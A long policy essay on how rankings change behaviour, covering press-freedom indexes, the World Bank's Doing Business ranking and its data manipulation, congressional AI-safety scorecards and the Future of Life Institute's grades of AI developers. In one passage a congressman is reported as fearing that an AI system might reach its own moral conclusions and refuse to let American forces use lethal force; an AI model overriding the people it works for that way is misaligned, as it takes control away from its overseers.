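RSF officials do not seem to think publishing ranks is enough. In the 2026 release, editorial director Anne Bocandé called for "firm guarantees and meaningful sanctions" (RSF). Alviani (2026), who directs RSF's Asia-Pacific bureau, wrote that the public in democracies must repeatedly press its representatives to act.

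### Reforms made for the Doing Business ranking

Government responses to the World Bank's ranking are much better documented. From 2003 to 2019 the Bank published an annual report, *Doing Business*, on how easy it was to start and run a small company in each country. It asked lawyers, accountants and freight agents about standard situations, such as getting a permit to build a particular kind of warehouse in the country's largest city. The 2006 edition was the first to rank all the countries covered.

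The World Bank officials who ran the Ease of Doing Business ranking expected it to create pressure. Doshi and colleagues quote a 2005 staff paper that compared the ranking to sports, where "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win". In 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered his government to raise Russia from 120th place to 20th by 2018. Indonesia's president set a target of 40th. More than 50 governments had committees that used the Bank's indicators to plan reforms.

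Between 2007 and 2014, countries with such committees made 2.7 relevant reforms a year, compared with 1.2 elsewhere. They also gained about one place in the ranking per reform, while other countries gained about half a place. Doshi and colleagues infer that the committees chose reforms for their effect on the rank. This is plausible, but the list of committees dates from 2015 and lacks their starting dates. Some governments may have created a committee after they started to rise in the ranking.

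Doshi and colleagues also tested whether reform sped up once the Bank published the full ranking. Countries had already been making it easier to start a business. Allowing for that trend, the number of procedures was about 2% lower in a given year after the ranking appeared, and the cost was about 5% lower. Both estimates are only marginally statistically significant, and the results for waiting time and minimum capital are not significant. They call the effects modest and note that the Bank had introduced its ratings gradually, which makes any break in the trend hard to detect. The Bank also began ranking every country at once, so there is no unranked group for comparison.

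The Indian case is better evidence of motives. Narendra Modi campaigned on India's poor rank before becoming prime minister in 2014, then set a target of 50th place and later 30th. The industry department drew up 46 proposals that closely followed the Bank's indicators. The government cut the time to register a business from 27 days to one. It also ranked the states on their reforms, and later considered ranking them on press freedom. Modi's finance minister used one of the state reform rankings in an election campaign to attack Bihar's chief minister, whose state was 21st.

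*The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, by the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, looked closely at ten countries and found big rises in rank but weak links to investment, jobs or growth. Morocco climbed from 128th to 53rd while its growth slowed. Business groups and foreign investors in India said they had not noticed any benefit from the improved scores. Other research supports some of the reforms, such as making it cheaper to register a company, though the studies do not always measure them as the Bank did.

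The links are weak partly because the indicators measured official procedures. The time to get a construction permit in the Bank's data had a correlation of only 0.23 with the time firms reported in surveys, and the correlation for electricity connections was 0.10. In one country that had thoroughly simplified its permits, businesses told the evaluators that they still had to meet an official who expected a bribe.

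Governments therefore made many of the changes the Bank scored but did much less to achieve the improvements it wanted. The evaluators found that some countries, including Morocco and Colombia, went beyond symbolic compliance, either going on to make reforms that the ranking did not count or using other evidence to choose reforms.

### Changing the data instead

Governments also had reason to influence the rater. The World Bank belongs to its member countries and depends on them for money, and in 2017 its managers were negotiating an increase in its capital. Chinese officials had complained that their country's 78th place did not reflect its reforms. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), a law firm's report for the Bank's board, describes what happened next.

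In October 2017, a draft of the World Bank's Doing Business 2018 report ranked China 85th. China's score had risen, but countries near it had improved more. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked how the ranking would change if the team added Hong Kong's figures to China's. That would have lifted China to 70th, but Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled it out for political reasons.

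The team finally looked for items where it could defend a different judgement, and changed three, covering business registration, lending law and taxes. China's score rose by nearly one point. In that part of the table, a one-point difference was worth seven places, and the published ranking put China 78th, the same as the year before.

Machen and colleagues concluded that pressure from Kim's staff and from Georgieva had led to the changes, but they found no proof that Kim had ordered them. They did not accuse Chinese officials of improper conduct. Georgieva said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role (quoted in Niepelt, *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*).

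The 2020 edition had similar problems. A draft list of the countries that had improved most put Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. A Bank director who had helped found the ranking told the team to find a way to move Jordan off the top, and the team raised Saudi Arabia's score until it came first. That change also altered the figures for the United Arab Emirates, though not its rank. The same director had the team leave out three reforms by Azerbaijan, which removed the country from the list. He defended that decision by saying he doubted the government's data.

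Saudi Arabia was also a customer of the Bank, which sold governments advice, including on how to improve their scores. Employees told the investigators that these sales gave the Bank a financial interest in good results.

The World Bank's *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* disclosed problems with the *Doing Business* report's data in August 2020. The Bank discontinued the report on September 16, 2021, the day after a law firm submitted its findings, and promised a new approach to assessing business conditions (World Bank, 2021). Paul Romer had been the Bank's chief economist and was responsible for the 2017 edition. In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, he recalls warning how easily someone could manipulate the rankings.

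The evidence that governments reformed for the sake of the ranking still stands, because Doshi and colleagues' figures on reforms end in 2014, before the 2018 edition. But the irregularities show that a valuable rank encourages the rated party to put pressure on the rater as well as to improve. RSF is less exposed to this pressure because governments do not own it. It receives French public money, but says that only 20% of its income comes from public institutions, according to DW Akademie. India's ambassador could argue with RSF's staff, but could not use a capital increase as a bargaining tool.

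### Why India climbed one ranking and not the other

The reforms that Doing Business rewarded did little to threaten the power of India's leaders. A shorter registration form inconveniences the officials who handled the old one, and some of them may lose bribes, but it does not weaken the prime minister. Repealing a law that the authorities use against reporters, or giving up control of advertising money, would make it easier for the press to criticize the government. Gupta calls the laws that lower India's score "deliberate legal choices".

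Another difference was how investors might react. In a survey experiment by Doshi and colleagues, 150 American investment professionals read the same economic facts about an unnamed country and rated how likely they were to recommend investing there, on a seven-point scale. Those who were also told that the country ranked 130th gave ratings about one point lower than those who were given no rank. A rank of 30th made no clear difference compared with no rank. If investors act as they answered, a government with a bad rank had reason to fear losing investment.

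It is doubtful that investors act on the World Bank's Doing Business ranking. The Bank's evaluators could not find a consistent link between a country's scores and foreign investment. But a government will respond if it believes investors are watching, and Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi promoted his target for the ranking on nearly every foreign trip for three years. Some American aid also depended on parts of the Bank's data. Reporters Without Borders (RSF) says that diplomats and the World Bank use its press-freedom index, but investors don't seem to buy or sell because of it.

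Governments could also change single indicators much more easily in the Bank's ranking than in RSF's. Counts of days, fees, procedures and documents made up 62.5% of the Bank's score, according to the first chapter of the Independent Evaluation Group's report. A ministry could often improve one of these counts by issuing a new rule, and the Bank would send a memo listing which rules to change. RSF's score depends on experts' impressions, and on violence by police officers, criminals and political activists whom a ministry may not control.

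These explanations are hard to separate because India's two rankings differed in all three ways. The Bank's own ranking offers a partial test, since investors could see every part of it. India made quick progress on procedures for starting a business, paying taxes and trading, and slower progress on insolvency, property registration and contract enforcement, which depend on courts and legal reform (Independent Evaluation Group). The audience was the same for all these reforms, so how easy each change was must have mattered. But slow courts are hard to fix even for a government that wants to, so the comparison does not show how much political cost mattered.

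Modi had also promised business-friendly policies before he took office, and might have made many of the same reforms without a ranking. If so, the Bank's ranking mainly affected which procedures his government simplified first.

RSF could learn more by publishing a second, shorter scorecard of items that a government can change in one step, such as whether defamation is a crime or how long police can hold a reporter without charge. Governments would then know exactly what to do, as they did with the Bank's indicators and the trafficking report. If they still did nothing, the likelier explanations would be that reform would hurt them politically or that no one would punish them for refusing, rather than that the changes were too difficult or vague.

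## Scoring politicians on AI safety

By December 2026, several people and organizations were sorting American politicians by their views on AI. They relied mostly on what the politicians had said, because Congress had held few votes on the subject.

### Who was keeping score

The closest thing to an AI safety scorecard was the AI Risk Record, a website Oz Amram launched in November. It gives members of Congress letter grades for their public statements on catastrophic risk, the danger that advanced AI could cause a disaster for all of humanity. In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, Amram (2026) counted 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress with an A or a B, the grades for members who take the risk seriously.

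Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, drafted all the grades. Amram then checked nearly every senator's grade and changed a few, but checked the House less thoroughly. If even one House grade in 20 were wrong, about 22 members would be affected, and an office that finds one error has an easy excuse to ignore the whole site.

Amram built on Zephaniah Roe's *What Washington Says About AGI*, from January 2026. Roe had Claude look up every member's statements and an OpenAI model score them. About 20 members took seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members. Roe checked some of the scores and thought they were reasonable but noisy.

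The 162 A's and B's in November do not show that concern had grown eightfold since January. Roe's January count of 20 was of members who expected AGI, and several of them worried only about losing a race with China. Amram graded concern about catastrophe, and the November count also includes newly elected members.

Another recent tracker, DConAI, covers more subjects and charts how support changes over time. Amram thinks it has had less human review than the AI Risk Record and has proposed merging the two.

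Anusha Mathur, an editor at NOTUS, sorted 256 members into "critical", "positive" and "mixed" based on their statements and the bills they had sponsored. These labels describe attitudes to AI in general, so a member who objects to data centers' electricity use could be grouped with one who fears extinction. Mills (2026) also mentions an AI Policy Scorecard that Newsweek published before the November midterms to assess lawmakers' positions, in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

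Public First Action, an advocacy group that favors stronger AI safeguards, sends a questionnaire to candidates for the House, the Senate, governor and attorney general. According to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate*, it covers transparency, children, jobs, national security, whistleblowers, and how federal and state governments should divide the work. The Center for Humane Technology's *Voter Guide* lists five questions for voters to ask candidates, with tips for judging the answers, and leaves the grading to voters.

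### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws out of President Trump's budget bill. The House had passed a ten-year version. Senators then cut it to five years and limited it to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new federal money for AI infrastructure and broadband, according to The Markup, a technology news site. Opponents ranged from the Teamsters union to the National Association of Evangelicals. Democrats were united against the moratorium, so a few Republican dissenters were enough to defeat it.

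This was probably the most important vote on AI that Congress had held, but it is nearly useless for a scorecard because only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the moratorium. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who wants new rules for AI, would get the same score as Mike Lee, a Utah Republican who wants looser permitting so that companies can build AI infrastructure faster. Mathur suggests that the proposal had become so unpopular that Senate Republicans had almost no choice but to reject it.

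One simple way to measure how much a vote reveals is to count the pairs of senators it separates, where one voted yes and the other no. A hundred senators make 4,950 pairs. In 2025 there were 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats (counting two independents who sit with them), so 2,459 of those pairs were from the same party. The same-party pairs matter most, because readers already know which party a senator belongs to.

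| Vote | All pairs separated | Same-party pairs separated |
|---|---|---|
| The moratorium, 99 to 1 | 99 (2%) | 52 (2%) |
| Invented party-line vote, 53 to 47 | 2,491 (50%) | 0 |
| Invented vote, 52 to 48, on which 10 Republicans and 5 Democrats cross over | 2,496 (50%) | 640 (26%) |

A scorecard needs some votes like the one in the last row, but not only those, because close votes that all split members at the same point make members look more extreme than they are.

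The House vote was no more useful, because members had to vote on the entire budget bill. A Republican who disliked the moratorium but wanted the tax cuts could not vote for the tax cuts without also voting for the moratorium.

Senators' actions before the outcome was clear are better evidence. A Republican who opposed the moratorium while party leaders still wanted it took some risk, unlike one who joined the other 98 senators once the outcome was clear. A rater could give credit only for positions announced before a certain date, but would then be scoring statements again. AJP Action (2026) had the same problem with its 2024 grades on Palestine, which relied more heavily on statements for senators because the Senate had offered fewer legislative opportunities.

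### What each indicator costs a politician

Without floor votes, a rater has four main kinds of evidence. The best indicator would require politicians to give something up and would distinguish between members who otherwise look alike.

| Indicator | Cost to the politician | Whom it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Very low | Members who talk about AI from those who don't |
| Questionnaire answer | Low at first, higher if an opponent or ally quotes it later | Candidates who reply, by what they promise |
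| Cosponsorship | Low for a bill that is going nowhere, higher if party leaders oppose it | The members who sign from everyone else |
| Committee vote | Moderate to high, because the text may become law | Members of that committee only |

An AI model can now collect statements from all 535 members of Congress cheaply, and Roe spent a few hundred dollars. But statements are also easy to make, and Amram plans to update the AI Risk Record every week, so a member's staff could probably improve a grade with a few strong posts on social media. A low grade is also ambiguous, because a member who has said nothing may be hostile, undecided or busy with other issues. A rater should list such members as having no record instead of failing them.

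A politician may also say different things to different people. Representative Dave Min, a California Democrat, said at a roundtable in 2026 that AI could lead to "a revolution on our hands". When Mathur emailed him that this put him in the "critical" group, he sent a milder statement about exciting innovation and new challenges, and she moved him to "mixed". His rating depended on which of his statements she had seen.

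A questionnaire solves part of this problem by asking everyone the same questions. Of the four, only the questionnaire treats challengers and incumbents alike, since a challenger may have no record in Congress. Campaign staff who know what the group wants to hear will often write the answers, so the questions need to be specific. Nearly everyone will say yes to "Do you support AI safety?" Fewer will say yes when asked whether the government should be able to stop a company from releasing a model, and a reporter can quote their answers two years later.

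Cosponsorship is useful for scoring because it is public and dated. Heritage Action tells members that they can raise their current scores by cosponsoring the bills it designates, which gives them an obvious next step. But members may collect points by cosponsoring bills they expect to fail. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

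Those bills did go through committee, where members can offer amendments and ask for recorded votes on them. A rater can learn more from a member's vote to weaken an audit requirement than from a speech about the dangers of AI. But most members do not sit on the relevant committee, so a rater would have to grade them on other evidence or leave them out.

Asking for a floor vote is another possible indicator. In September 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House members can sign a discharge petition, which forces a vote once 218 members sign. For members of the majority party, signing is politically harder than cosponsoring because it defies the leaders who decide what reaches the floor.

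### Three bills as indicators

Three bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, were before Congress in early December 2026. All of them would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate such models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them:

| Bill | Who is behind it | Main differences |
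|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organizations check models; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Companies need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies; binding standards; developers are liable for some unintended harm; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

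These bills do not yet give a rater much to score. Members cannot cosponsor a discussion draft, and the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs published *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) only on November 19. All pending bills will expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Early January is therefore a good time to tell every office which bills will count toward its score.

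A senator cannot cosponsor a House bill, so unless sponsors introduce matching versions, senators could get credit only for MONITOR and representatives only for the other two bills. A B in the Senate would then be based on different bills from a B in the House.

Deciding which bills deserve points is also hard. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the original FRONTIER Act in July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill struck the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, as unusually promising, but it would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. A group that cared most about federal oversight would have given the six sponsors points, while one that cared most about state laws might have taken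 points away. Trahan's revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte, who led the July version with her, is not formally a sponsor. Anyone counting sponsors has to record which version each member sponsored.

Counting support for all three bills would at least distinguish between members, since some will back only the mildest, but it would not rank them neatly from weak to strong. Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the strongest bill, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and a member worried about fast progress might reasonably prefer something that takes effect sooner.

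Votes on single amendments would be clearer. A vote on removing SAFE's limits on the growth of capabilities, for example, would show who supports those limits, separately from liability or licensing. Such votes may become more informative in 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the party to divide over AI because many different kinds of Democrat won in November.

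### Could a low grade cost anyone a seat?

The November 2026 midterms are the best available test of whether voters punish politicians for a poor grade on AI. On the whole, voters disliked the industry but did not base their votes on that. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, said AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%, according to Mills. Voters still named AI companies, along with health insurers and drug companies, as industries Democrats should crack down on.

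Data centers were a stronger issue. Big majorities of voters opposed building them in their own communities, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), and the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. This is not much use to a group that grades members on catastrophic risk, because a politician can oppose a data center over its water use and also oppose testing AI models.

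Campaign spending could punish politicians for their positions on AI even if voters are not thinking about AI. Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million for or against AI across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network around Public First Action, to which Anthropic gave $20 million, is on the other side (Transformer, *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*).

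The two sides fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who coauthored the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had cosponsored the same law and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. An AI safety scorecard would have given both men high grades, so the result doesn't show that supporting AI safety makes a candidate lose, or that $15 million in support is enough to elect one.

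The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. He made the industry's money a campaign issue and won his race for the state Senate. In November, Leading the Future's groups spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that the industry's PACs did poorly and the safety PACs "won big", so members of Congress will fear the industry less. The evidence that the industry's PACs did poorly is stronger than the evidence that the safety PACs succeeded. Most Republicans backed by either side in close races lost, and a PAC that backed Democrats in a landslide year would have looked successful however much it spent.

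The formula for key-vote alerts helps show how weak the threat is. On its invented scale, losing a seat counts as a loss of 100 and voting the group's way as a loss of 4. The 68 seats were about one in seven of those up for election. If a low grade brings a one-in-seven chance of AI money in the next race, and that money raises the risk of defeat by 5 percentage points, the expected loss is 100 × 1/7 × 0.05, or about 0.7, far below 4. The money would have to raise the risk by more than 28 points to change the vote.

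The midterms may have helped more by reducing the political harm members expect from voting the safety group's way. If members used to vote against safety bills partly because they feared Leading the Future, and no longer do, that harm might fall from 4 to 1. A much smaller threat, or even embarrassment, could then be enough to change their votes.

### What the three views predict

The NOTUS survey gives some support to the view that grades work through reputation, which implies that politicians would care about an AI grade with no money behind it. Mathur emailed all the members she had sorted, and 48 gave an interview or sent a statement. Anxious staff told her that "critical" oversimplified their bosses' views, and about a dozen Democrats ended up in "mixed" instead. Only one Democrat in the "positive" group objected, and the only Republican office that wanted a change asked to move from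 "mixed" to "positive".

This shows that offices notice labels, but the labels changed only what the offices said. They also pushed Democrats away from the position a safety group would want. A rater can reduce this risk by naming a specific policy, such as independent testing of advanced models, so that a high grade does not make a member sound hostile to technology. It should also send each office its draft grade before publication, which would catch errors and give the member a chance to improve the grade.

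On the gaming view, members will do whatever earns points with the least effort. They will make more statements and cosponsor more bills, but avoid amendments that might offend a donor. A rater can limit how much statements count toward the grade and give more weight to committee and floor votes. It can also leave votes on funding for the new regulator out of the formula and use them to check whether higher grades reflect real support for AI safety.

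People who stress sanctions would expect the grades to have little effect until a group with money or organized voters uses them. So far, campaign spending has not closely matched the grades. A Republican PAC tied to Public First Action ran ads for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who wants to restrict foreign adversaries' access to AI chips. Roe had judged that Ricketts was concerned only about losing to China. If Public First based its spending on a published grade, members of Congress would know what would help or hurt them. That would make the grade more influential, but also easier to dismiss as the work of a group funded by an AI company.

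Timing matters on all three views. In the report-card trials, Delhi's councilors had two years' notice, and Ugandan councilors improved only where their seats were competitive. The AI Risk Record appeared 16 days after the midterms, too late to inform voters but early enough to influence the next Congress. A group that announces its criteria in January 2027 gives House members nearly two years before they face voters again. Members in close districts and those who could face a serious primary challenger would probably respond the most.

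### The risk of making AI safety partisan

Congress was already dividing over AI. In the NOTUS survey, nearly 70% of Republicans were generally positive about AI and nearly 60% of Democrats were generally critical of it. Less than 15% of each party shared the other party's majority view. In 2024, all 24 members of a House task force, half from each party, had backed the same 85 recommendations.

The parties divide less clearly over catastrophic risk. Roe found no partisan pattern in who took AGI seriously, though most of the members who worried most about extinction were Democrats, which troubled Roe. Republicans such as Hawley and Maloy have gone further than many Democrats. The Office of Rep. Dave Min describes a quiet gathering where Republicans and Democrats both raised worries. One Republican, John McGuire of Virginia, feared that an AI system might reach its own moral conclusions and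 refuse to let American forces use lethal force.

A scorecard could deepen the split between the parties. In early December two of the three frontier bills had only Democratic sponsors, so points for cosponsoring them would go almost entirely to Democrats. Journalists would report the average for each party, and Republicans in safe districts might take pride in an F, as conservatives once did in a zero from ADA. Some Republicans want their own version of the policy. In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, Spicer (2026) urges the party to write Trump's AI accord into law before 2028, but a rater who counts only licensing bills would give no credit for that.

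A group can score safety measures separately from data centers, jobs and other subjects on which the parties already disagree, give priority to items with sponsors from both parties, and show how each member compares with others in the same party. A Republican who scores 40% in a party averaging 10% then gets some recognition. But a rater should not pick easy items just to make the parties look equal, because if most Republicans oppose mandatory testing, voters who care about it need to know.

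### Tax rules for charities

American charities that receive tax-deductible gifts may not support or oppose candidates for office. The Internal Revenue Service's Revenue Ruling 78-248 allows them to publish the votes of all members of Congress on a wide range of subjects without comment, but not to distribute a guide to votes on one subject widely among voters during a campaign. Revenue Ruling 80-282 let a charity mark which votes matched its own views in a newsletter that went to its usual few thousand readers, covered every incumbent, and was not timed to an election. An AI safety charity that mailed letter grades to voters in the October before an election would run a serious risk of breaking the rule against supporting or opposing candidates. Advocacy groups that give up tax-deductible donations have more freedom to publish such grades, as long as campaigning is not their main activity.

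### Briefings instead of grades

ControlAI, an advocacy group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, lobbies British lawmakers without grading them. Its staff brief lawmakers privately on the risk of extinction, ask them to sign a public statement, and encourage those who sign to speak or act in Parliament. The statement warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. The group publicizes its supporters but doesn't give bad marks to lawmakers who decline.

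By May 5, 2026, after 16 months, 125 lawmakers had signed, 93 from the House of Commons and the House of Lords and 32 from the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had about three full-time policy advisers in Britain and held more than 160 meetings. Of the lawmakers who did not support the campaign before a meeting, about 48.5% signed. These figures come from an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, cowritten by lgonza, that describes the campaign as one of the fastest and most efficient in recent British political history.

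The signatures are real, and a fixed text makes them easier to compare than the scattered remarks that Amram and Roe had to interpret. The claim about speed is weaker. The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other campaigns, including the People's Pledge, which signed up 87 members of the Commons in about 12 months to support a referendum on leaving the European Union. ControlAI's 93 Westminster signatories were split almost equally between the two houses, so it had only about 46 from the Commons after 16 months. That is about 3 a month, compared with more than 7 for the People's Pledge. In ControlAI's favor, the People's Pledge started with far more public support and better connections, so any ranking of the campaigns is a matter of judgement.

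The coauthors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded. They disclose this and say that ControlAI could comment on the draft. They also chose the comparison campaigns and rated the statement as a demanding request of politicians. That rating is debatable, because members of the governing party were only asking the government to do what it had already promised.

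There is little evidence yet that the campaign has changed lawmakers' conduct. Two debates in the Lords followed the briefings, and in March 2026, eleven members from three parties sponsored an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. It was drafted with ControlAI's input, so the campaign can claim some credit, but the Commons had not considered it when the assessment appeared. Lawmakers who accept a meeting about extinction are also likely to be more worried than those who refuse, and AI was in the news throughout those 16 months, so some signatories might have spoken up anyway.

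In the United States, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices within about nine months, using the equivalent of little more than one full-time employee. A group that plans to publish grades could also brief politicians first, much as ACODE trained Ugandan councilors before scoring them. With limited staff, the group could choose at random which offices to brief early, then compare how those members and the rest vote on the first amendments of 2027.

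## Scoring AI developers on safety

AI companies publish a lot about their safety work, so a group that grades them has much more to read than a group that grades Congress. But it has few ways to check whether what the companies publish is true.

The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Since December 2024 it has published four editions of its AI Safety Index, which grades each leading developer from A+ to F. The institute writes in its summary of the latest edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), that competition may reward profit over safety, and that it wants to counter this with "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

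### How the institute reaches a grade

For the summer 2026 edition the institute graded nine companies. It chose them mainly from a public leaderboard of AI models and made sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff gathered company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports up to June 3, and emailed every company a survey of 35 questions. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, according to the full report, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026):

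| Domain | Indicators | Example of an indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Whether outsiders test a model before its release |
| Current harms | 9 | Scores on safety benchmarks |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Whether the company sets measurable limits on risk |
| Existential safety | 4 | Whether it has a strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | How well it protects whistleblowers |
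| Information sharing | 10 | Whether it publishes the standing instructions it gives its models |

A safety framework is a document in which a company describes the dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them.

Seven reviewers, most of them professors of AI or governance, then gave each company a letter grade in each domain. Written standards guided the grading, but each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and some skipped domains outside their expertise. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the reviewers' numbers within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores. It keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

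Each domain counts for a sixth of a company's score, regardless of how many indicators it has. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each of the four safety framework indicators would count for 1/24 of the score, and each of the ten on information sharing would count for 1/60.

The institute says it cannot verify what companies report and "must assume" that their official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. It also leaves out some important subjects, such as spending on protecting models from theft, because companies disclose too little about them.

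### Grades over four editions

The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), covered six companies. The institute has since added three and changed both the indicators and the panel:

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Companies that answered the survey | 2 of 6 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |
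| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | | | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
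| DeepSeek | | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | | | | F (0.33) |

The biggest general rise in scores came between the first two editions, and much of it probably reflects the new indicators. In 2024 the transparency and communication domain covered topics such as lobbying and testimony to policymakers. By July 2025 the institute had renamed it information sharing, and it mostly covered disclosures, such as a model's standing instructions. Anthropic's grade in that domain rose from D+ (scores from 1.3 up to 1.7) to A- (3.7 up to 4.0), which accounts for between 0.33 and 0.45 of the 0.51 rise in its total score.

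Changes in the review panel may also affect scores. Only four reviewers have served on all four panels. In December 2025, when two reviewers had just joined, Zhipu's score rose by 0.50 and DeepSeek's by 0.65, while no other company gained more than 0.32. One of the new reviewers directs an AI safety institute in Beijing and may have been more familiar with what Chinese companies do under Chinese rules. But this reviewer also served on the 2026 panel, when both companies' scores fell, so the panel cannot be the whole explanation.

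### When a small change moves a letter

A company gets the highest letter whose value its score reaches. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI's 2.28 in July 2026 is a C, down from a C+ seven months earlier, when it scored 2.31. The report's table marks the drop with a downward arrow, although 2.28 is listed as a C+ in the text just above it. Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07, more than twice as much, but it kept its C because its score stayed just above 2.0.

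One reviewer could account for OpenAI's fall. If five reviewers graded its risk assessment and one gave it a C where another person would have given a B, the domain average would fall by 0.2 and the total by 0.2 ÷ 6, or about 0.03.

The institute's headline that no company scored above a C+ also depends on these cut-offs. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.03 in December 2025 and by 0.04 in July 2026.

Companies can also raise their letter grade without making their models any safer. In July 2026 xAI had a D, worth 1.0, for information sharing. Raising that to a B-, worth 2.7, would add 1.7 ÷ 6, or about 0.28, to its total, taking it from 0.65 to 0.93 and from an F to a D-. (If its D was nearer the top of the range, the gain would be smaller but still enough for a D-.) xAI could do this without running another safety test, by publishing a full description of how it wants its models to behave, reporting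 to the G7's voluntary transparency scheme and answering the institute's survey. To gain as much from risk assessment, it would have to run tests that the reviewers said were missing, such as tests of whether its models can speed up AI research.

### What companies did after the grades

When the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* came out, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks. Meta and xAI have since done so, and the index's winter edition (2025) listed this as progress for both.

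The Future of Life Institute's grades probably had little to do with companies publishing safety frameworks. All six companies in the first edition had promised at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write them, seven months before the institute graded anyone. Amazon and Microsoft, which the institute has never graded, also signed in Seoul and published frameworks. Z.ai has appeared in every edition and still has not published one, although the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) specifically advised it in July 2025 to keep its Seoul promise.

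Since January 2026 the law has given AI developers a stronger reason to publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a framework and comply with it, and New York's RAISE Act has similar provisions. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI also push companies to assess serious risks, and companies can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice. Mistral signed both that code and the Seoul commitments, but had published no framework by June 2026.

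The institute's advice on whistleblowing is a better test of its influence because it involved one easy step. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only company that had published its whistleblowing policy. The institute recommended that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta publish theirs as a way to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort". A year later only Anthropic had done so, though Google DeepMind and Meta had revealed some details. The grades may have contributed, but so may SB 53, which protects employees who report serious risks.

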